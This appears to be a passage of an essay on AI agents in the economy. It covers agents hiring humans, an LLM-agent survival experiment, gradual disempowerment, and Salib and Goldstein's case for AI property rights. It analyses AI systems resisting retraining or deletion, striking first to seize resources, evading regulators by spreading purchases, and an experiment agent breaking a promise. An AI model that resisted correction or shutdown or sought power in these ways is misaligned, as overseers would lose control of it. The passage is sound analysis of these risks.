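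Most of the employers also appear to be human. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings collected on May 31. Their labels attributed 676 to humans, 72 to agents or bots, and 31 to "other". The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 displayed names, and nobody outside the site can verify the labels. More than half of all the listings had already been cancelled.

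The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, confirmed in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the jobs. In October, for example, the artist Peter Weiler tried out the site by paying someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". Even when an agent does the hiring, it usually works for a company or developer, according to *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (JURIST, 2026).

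Another job offered €9 for walking in slow circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason, but someone did it. Workers who don't know what a job is for can't refuse it because of its purpose. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31% of listings asked workers to prove their identity, but workers had no reliable way to check whether the employer was a person or a program.

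### What can other people still withhold?

With 1,800 workers for every listing, one person's refusal makes little difference unless almost everyone else refuses the job too. Other things an agent needs come from fewer suppliers.

| What the agent needs | Who supplies it? | If one supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Very many people | Someone else will often accept |
| Computing power | Many hosting companies | The agent can rent elsewhere |
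| A leading AI model | A few developers | The agent must use a rival's model or a weaker one that anyone can download |
| A way to pay | A few card networks and large stablecoin issuers | The agent may lose access to many sellers, or to its savings if an issuer freezes its wallet |
| An account on a large platform | The platform itself | The agent loses the customers it reached there |

Five of the six OpenLife agents ran on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so each of those companies could have cut off at least one of them. The sixth ran on a downloaded model, which its developer could not withdraw, but the owner of the computer it ran on could still have turned the computer off.

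When an AI agent has few suppliers, they could all refuse to serve it, but they won't necessarily do so. If three developers offer similar models and two refuse a profitable agent, the third gains the business, and the more the agent earns, the stronger the incentive to serve it. The three could agree to refuse together, but agreements among competitors to shut out a customer can create antitrust problems. A group strong enough to stop a dangerous agent could also shut out a harmless one that competes with its members.

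Income therefore gives an agent the most independence where many suppliers compete. It gives the agent less independence from a platform or payment company with no close substitute, provided that company can recognise the agent and is willing to lose its business.

### An experiment with agents that need energy

A group of agents might also support members that can't cover their own costs. In *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026), Zhang and Shang tested whether agents would do this without being told to trade or cooperate. They used 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models.

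Each agent began with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day and 0.08 for each call to its model, and in most of the worlds an agent that ran out stopped permanently. An agent that never worked would last less than 13 days of the 25-day simulation. Three cybersecurity puzzles a day carried rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could talk, vote and give each other energy.

In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers totalling 135 units. Thirty-four of the transfers went to agents that couldn't afford the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running after paying it. Agents also made loans, and some candidates for leader promised puzzles in return for votes. One candidate promised another agent a place, won the election and gave all three places to others. It later admitted to that agent that it had broken its promise.

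The leader's powers mattered more than the title. In half the main worlds the leader decided who got the puzzles, and in the other half the computer assigned them at random. Work and energy were shared less equally when the leader decided, but there were fewer working days when nobody got a puzzle.

Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which agents didn't need energy to continue. Transfers fell to 1, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where they did. But agents still competed over the puzzles and made 36 promises about access to them. By contrast, removing the instruction to survive barely changed how often agents rescued each other. The rules about energy seem to have influenced the agents' behaviour more than the wording of their goal.

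These agents were far from self-sufficient. In the main worlds they solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units of energy, but the researchers had given them 2,736 at the start. The puzzles were the only source of new energy, and no humans took part as customers or competitors.

The samples were small, with only three worlds for each combination of model family and leadership rule. Zhang and Shang also ran one world without any work, and no agent there transferred energy. But those agents had little reason to share energy, because they reached a separate limit on model calls before their energy ran out. The experiment shows that some agents will help others keep running under these rules, but it doesn't show whether they would do so with real money.

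### Sealed and open agent economies

Agents that trade mainly with each other lose less when people refuse to buy from them. Suppose an agent has costs of $80 a day and sells $100 of services a day, $90 to other agents and $10 to people. If every human customer leaves, it still makes a profit of $10 a day. If it instead sold $90 to people and $10 to agents, it would lose $70 a day. But the other agents' money may still come from human principals, who could tell their agents to stop buying.

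Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, distinguish agent markets by how easily the markets and the human economy affect each other. They call a sealed market impermeable and an open one permeable. Either kind may be designed or emerge without a plan.

Suppose two people's agents want the same hotel room. One gives way in return for credits and later uses them to get a booking that matters more to its user. If the credits are good only for settling such conflicts, an agent with a million of them still can't hire a lawyer or anyone else, but it could if it were able to exchange them for dollars. People could set limits on that exchange and check large transfers, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest some human oversight there.

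A completely sealed market would be useless, as they point out, because even in the hotel example someone eventually sleeps in a real room. But a partly sealed market could contain a crisis. If agents used the same money and markets as everyone else, a crash among them could spread to people who had never dealt with them, as the Flash Crash did.

Tomašev and colleagues expect an open agent economy to emerge by accident unless someone intervenes. No single company can keep it closed, because if only one shop accepts agents' credits, it gets all the agents' business while everyone shares the risk of a crash. Keeping the market partly sealed would require common rules and someone to enforce them against businesses that profit from breaking them.

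### Do economies need people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy even if no AI system tried to take it from them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. To make money, a company must usually sell something people want and pay people to help produce it. The economy therefore serves people partly because companies need them as customers and workers.

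This need could weaken if AI did most work better and more cheaply. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and without large-scale redistribution households would have less to spend. Businesses would respond more to whoever had the money, including other businesses and AI systems. A strike would achieve little if software could replace the strikers, and a boycott would achieve little if the boycotters bought only a small share of the product.

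Disempowerment could begin while people were getting richer. Suppose an economy produces $100 worth of goods and people buy $70 worth. AI raises output to $1,000, and people's spending rises to $140. At the same prices, they can buy twice as much, but their share of output has fallen from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Even in a growing economy, a tenant could be worse off if rents tripled while incomes doubled.

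Agents that fund themselves would strengthen this process, but the argument applies equally to software owned by ordinary companies.

### Could people keep the capital?

One reply is that people would still own the companies. If wages fell to zero but people owned everything, they would receive all the profit, and businesses would still compete to sell them things. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might prosper through ownership, government redistribution or a basic income. But they doubt that this would keep people in control, because AI systems would make more of the decisions, and those decisions would be too fast and complex for owners to follow.

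Ownership would also have to be widespread. Someone who lives on wages and owns no shares would lose an income and gain nothing from higher profits unless the government taxed AI companies and shared the money, which voters could demand. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a state funded by AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens than one that depends on their work, and that rich companies would use their influence to resist these taxes. Their argument is a reason to set up redistribution early, while governments still depend on workers' taxes, but it doesn't prove that redistribution would fail.

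*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slowed, people might have time to find new work, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, whereas AI could eventually compete across almost all mental work. Present figures can't settle this. Labour's share of US output has been fairly stable for over a century, but no machine could do most office jobs during that period.

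The ownership reply also depends on who may own capital. Under Delaware's draft, every AI-run company has a member who can claim its profits. A company without members, like the one Bayern proposed, could reinvest all its profits because it would have no owners to pay. If its wealth grew by 10% a year while total wealth grew by 3%, its share of the total would double in under eleven years. Its returns would probably fall as it grew, and governments could tax it. Even so, people could keep all the shares they own today and still end up with a smaller part of the economy.

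## Would contract and property rights give AI systems a reason to keep the peace?

An AI system that owned property and traded with people would have something to lose by attacking them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should therefore let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They propose these rights to protect humans, and their argument assumes only that AI systems pursue goals and respond to incentives, not that they are conscious or can suffer.

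The AI systems in this argument are more independent than today's agents. They plan about as well as people, want some things that people don't, and are strong enough that either side could lose a fight.

### Why each side might strike first

Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. The developer can take everything the system earns, retrain it to pursue other goals, or delete it. Salib and Goldstein expect developers to retrain or delete any system whose goals differ from theirs, since a system that shares 80% of its owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40%. Retraining or deletion would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it resisted, the police and the government would side with the developer. Each side would then want to disable the other completely, because a weakened opponent could recover and retaliate.

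The payoffs below are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if both kept the peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

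These numbers are based on the assumptions that a surprise attack usually succeeds and that a war between two prepared sides destroys much of what they are fighting over. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible, including some that would lead each side to keep the peace if it expected the other to. They cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals, but developers can still switch those models off easily.

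Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but only if the payoffs are right. Suppose the law let people keep most of an AI's work but made them treat it well enough that obeying was worth 1,500 to it, which left people with 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and people would rather have 3,500 than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make the AI obey. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would not offer the deal. Even when the deal works, anything the AI gains comes out of people's share, so the AI has reason to expect them to break their promise.

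### How repeated trade changes the choice

Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary contracts between humans and AIs, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If either side broke the agreement, a court could award damages, and both sides would still be there to trade again. If they signed a contract not to attack each other, there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack.

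In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack yields 5,000 but ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 and can keep earning. If both sides expect to trade indefinitely, both do best by keeping the peace.

Contract rights alone would be worth little to an AI. If its developer could legally empty its account the next day, the AI would have no reason to earn anything. If people could legally destroy its computers, they could threaten to do so unless the AI worked for free. The AI would therefore also need property rights and the right to sue. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of merchants it convicted. Foreign merchants could not recover their loans from anyone the Inquisition had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchants.

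The argument does not extend to every human right. Foreign companies and immigrants can trade without the right to vote, so an AI probably could too. Salib and Goldstein think giving an AI rights to privacy, to copy itself or to improve its own abilities would make people less safe.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would generally just increase the number needed for peace, but this is true only at very low discount rates. If payments are discounted as in the Klein and Leffler example, an endless series of payments of 3 is worth more than 5,000 only if the rate is below 0.06% per trade (3/0.0006 = 5,000). If the two sides traded every day, they could discount the future by up to about 24% a year and still prefer peace. If they traded once a month, the limit would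 be about 0.7% a year, and above it no number of trades would be enough. More valuable trades would raise these limits.

The model also gives a successful attacker 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. That makes sense if war would destroy those earnings. If the attacker could keep them, it would compare the 5,000 only with its future earnings from trade, so its past earnings would not deter it from attacking. Peace would also break down if the parties knew which trade would be their last, as honesty does in Klein and Leffler's model. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires trade with no fixed end.

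Even then, each side has to trust the other not to attack. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so if it expects an attack, it should attack too. If future trade is worth 6,000 in total, trading is better only when the chance that the other side attacks is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, that chance can be as high as 83%.

Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights early could build this trust. People would be giving up some control over systems they could still dominate, and that sacrifice would show that they meant to cooperate. But Salib and Goldstein also expect that people could withdraw the rights if AI systems did something frightening. The easier it is to withdraw the rights, the less an AI can rely on them.

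People might also be tempted to seize AI systems' earnings. Suppose the systems owned $1 trillion and trade with them brought people $50 billion a year. At a 10% discount rate, that trade would be worth $500 billion, so taking the $1 trillion would pay if the systems could not fight back. Salib and Goldstein observe that few governments tax foreign companies so heavily that the companies' property rights become worthless, because the governments would lose the benefits of their business. In this example, the seized wealth would be worth twice as much as the lost trade.

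### Would people still have anything to sell?

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something that AI systems want. At first, people could sell land, computers or electricity. Once they had sold these, they would have only their work to offer, and AI systems might be better at every job.

An AI can gain from hiring a person even for a job it does faster itself, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can service four servers in an hour and a person can service one. If the AI could instead spend that hour of computing time on research worth $1,000 to it, servicing one server costs it $250 of research. If a person will do the job for $30, the AI gains $220 by hiring them. If the AI became twice as productive at research but no faster at servicing servers, doing the job itself would cost $500, and it would have even more reason to hire someone.

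The $250 is only the most the AI would pay. If many people wanted the job, competition could push the wage far lower. If cheaper computing reduced the AI's own cost to $2 an hour, it would not pay a person more than that. Eight hours of work would then earn at most $16, which would not cover food and rent of $80 a day.

In *44*, an episode of his podcast, Daniel Filan (2025) raised the problem of low wages with Salib, who agreed that a large enough surplus of workers could push pay almost to zero. Filan added that a very advanced AI might find it hard to explain a job to a person. If giving instructions took 20 minutes of computing time, it would cost the AI in the example $333, so it would be cheaper for the AI to service the server itself.

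An AI's incentive to keep the peace also depends on what it is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could conserve them by hiring people. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy might prefer to do the work itself and take control of the power supply, because people need energy too. They suggest that a more capable AI could solve this problem by building new power plants, which would leave it short of chips instead.

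If both sides learned that human work would lose its value in ten years, they would know when trade would end, and each would have a reason to attack first. Salib told Filan that he still favoured studying how long human work will stay valuable, because people could use the answer to shape what happens later.

Trade could also keep the peace without leaving people much influence. Someone who earned a living cleaning server racks might be safe from attack and still have no say in what AI systems did with the rest of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome gradual disempowerment.

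### Could a stronger AI simply take everything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that an AI far more capable than people would have no need to trade for their resources because it could take them. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not restrain an AI that could win at almost no cost. But they think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, because it would need to defeat people before they could do serious damage, including to the things it wanted.

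They give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect an average of 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that.

A stronger AI would demand better terms. If it had a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1% of resources, it could expect to get about 98% of all resources by fighting. It would agree to peace only if people kept less than 2%. Both sides would still be better off without a war, but people would have lost almost everything.

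People could try to make an AI lose more by attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, much as a retreating army burns its crops. People could manage without those chips more easily than the AI could. But the system would have to survive sabotage by a very capable opponent, and a false alarm could do great economic damage.

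*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights, the numbers that define the model, and the computing power it needs to exist. It argues that highly capable systems would have a lasting reason to support this legal order, because it would also protect them from one another. That is a reason for AI systems to want laws among themselves, but not necessarily laws that include people.

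### Would rights help AI systems prepare for a later war?

An AI could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or research to make itself stronger. Even if it had been peaceful, it might then become powerful enough that it no longer needed peace.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would rarely make matters worse. They argue that a weak system would remain controllable even if it had some money, and that people could not stop an overwhelmingly strong one whether or not it had rights. For systems between these extremes, their model predicts that one without rights will attack. Rights would at worst delay the conflict, though Salib and Goldstein admit that people might then face a stronger opponent.

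This reply depends heavily on war being almost certain without rights. If a system without rights had a 20% chance of attacking and people would win half the time, their chance of defeat would be 10%. If rights reduced the chance of an attack to 12%, but the system had become so strong that people would always lose, their chance of defeat would rise to 12%. If an attack were certain without rights, the same rights would reduce their chance of defeat from 50% to 12%.

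Rights could come with duties that make this build-up harder. The law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or improve themselves without human supervision, and require them to report how they use their computing power. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI with property has something to lose if it disobeys. They would base penalties on how much a violation helps the AI gain power, because buying a weapon causes no damage until someone uses it.

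Regulators would still need to discover the violation. An AI could try to hide its purchases by spreading them among several companies, as Hoel and Aguirre fear machine corporations would do. A fine would also deter it less if it expected to be strong enough soon to ignore the court.

### Would anyone build an AI that keeps its earnings?

Training an advanced AI system can be very expensive, and a company might not pay for one that could leave and work for somebody else. Salib told Filan that companies might respond by building less independent systems or by moving to countries that gave AI systems no rights. Filan suggested that the proposal could effectively pause development of advanced systems, which people who fear AI might welcome.

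A company could instead receive part of what its system earned. Salib suggested perhaps 15% or 20% of revenue, until investors had received a capped return such as 100 times their investment. Suppose a system cost $1 billion to build and earned $2 billion a year. A 20% share would bring in $400 million a year and repay the investment in two and a half years. Reaching the $100 billion cap would take 250 years, so the cap would hardly discourage investors. But a company could take the whole $2 billion a year if it owned the system outright, so it would still have a strong reason to move to a country without AI rights.

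The payments would also work like a tax on trade. If a job cost the AI $90 and the customer paid $100, a 20% charge on the price would turn a $10 profit into a $10 loss. The AI would refuse the job, and each lost trade would slightly weaken its reason to keep the peace.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that AI systems would work harder and innovate more if they could keep some of their earnings. It cites an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. Even if AI systems consumed half of all resources, people would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without those rights. If rights raised annual growth from 3% to 5%, that would take about 36 years. The comparison with serfs is uncertain because hunger and fatigue affected how hard serfs worked, whereas an AI's effort may depend mostly on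 its training.

### Who holds the contract after an AI copies itself?

Suppose an AI borrows $1 million and then makes a copy of itself. Both remember taking out the loan, and each tells the lender that the other owes the money. If the law held both responsible, one's mistake could bankrupt the other. If it held only the original responsible, the AI could move its money to the copy and leave the lender unpaid.

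Salib and Goldstein do not settle how to count AI systems. Their model treats all of them as one player, which they consider reasonable if copies share the same goals and can coordinate. Salib told Filan that company law might offer a solution, since it already gives a single legal identity to a changing group of people and property. If each AI had its own registered company, as *How to Count AIs* proposes, a lender would at least know whose assets to claim.

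The number of independent AI systems also affects the argument for peace. If there are many, one could attack while the others were content to trade, and people might then try to shut down all of them. A peaceful system that expected this would have a reason to attack first, however much it earned from trade.

### Rights with an off-switch

Opponents of AI rights, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worry that such rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon answer this objection in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They consider future systems that the law might recognise as natural persons, with a right to continued existence, but they do not argue that anyone should build such systems.

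Alexander and Simon's proposal depends on the difference between suspending a system and deleting it. A computer can save an AI's weights and current state and restart the AI later. They argue that suspension would restrict the AI's liberty but not end its existence, so the law could treat suspension like quarantine. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also suggests that taking an AI offline temporarily need not cause it lasting harm.

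Under the proposal, a trusted monitoring system that was not itself a legal person would look for signs of danger and could suspend an AI immediately. A board of people and AI systems would then review the case. The AI could not attend, so a representative it had chosen in advance would speak for it. If the board kept the AI suspended, there would be further reviews, and the government might have to justify each extension. Permanent deletion would require a trial and the same safeguards as a death penalty case.

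An AI that expected to run again would have less reason to resist. A promise to preserve it might also be easier to believe than a promise to let it work freely, because storing a model is relatively cheap. Alexander and Simon point out that Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

But the board might also order retraining, which could change an AI's goals. Salib and Goldstein count retraining as an attack because it could stop the AI from pursuing its current goals, even if a similar system continued to exist. A long suspension could do the same to an AI with an urgent goal. An off-switch would therefore best preserve the peace if suspensions were short and retraining was rare, but those limits would be hard to maintain for the most dangerous systems.

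### Does trade keep the peace between states?

Nobody has tested whether property rights would stop a powerful AI from attacking people, so Salib and Goldstein look to human conflicts for evidence. They cite Saumitra Jha's finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial by Jha and Moses Shayo, in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Because the trial was randomised, the result can't be explained by peaceful people choosing to trade more. But it measured the votes of people who already live alongside other voters, and their situation is very different from that of an AI deciding whether to attack.

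The evidence that trade makes wars between states less likely is disputed. A 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider, which Salib and Goldstein cite, found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Countries may also trade more because they expect to remain at peace. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), an earlier summary of Salib and Goldstein's argument, says that economically connected countries are less likely to fight because of the benefits of trade. Their 2026 article says only that these benefits may be the reason.

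Salib gave Filan the example of Guatemala, whose resources the United States could seize by force but prefers to buy. The example also shows the limits of the argument, because trade between the two countries did not stop the CIA from organising a coup in Guatemala in 1954. The coup came after the government had expropriated land from an American fruit company, although fear of communism also played a part.

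Trade may also fail to keep the peace when one side is quickly becoming stronger. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as a possible example of a preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival becomes too powerful. The European powers traded heavily with each other in 1914. AI systems could become stronger much faster than a country can, so people would have more reason to strike early and the systems would have more reason to expect it. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without supervision, but to avoid this danger, companies would also have to stop building stronger systems.
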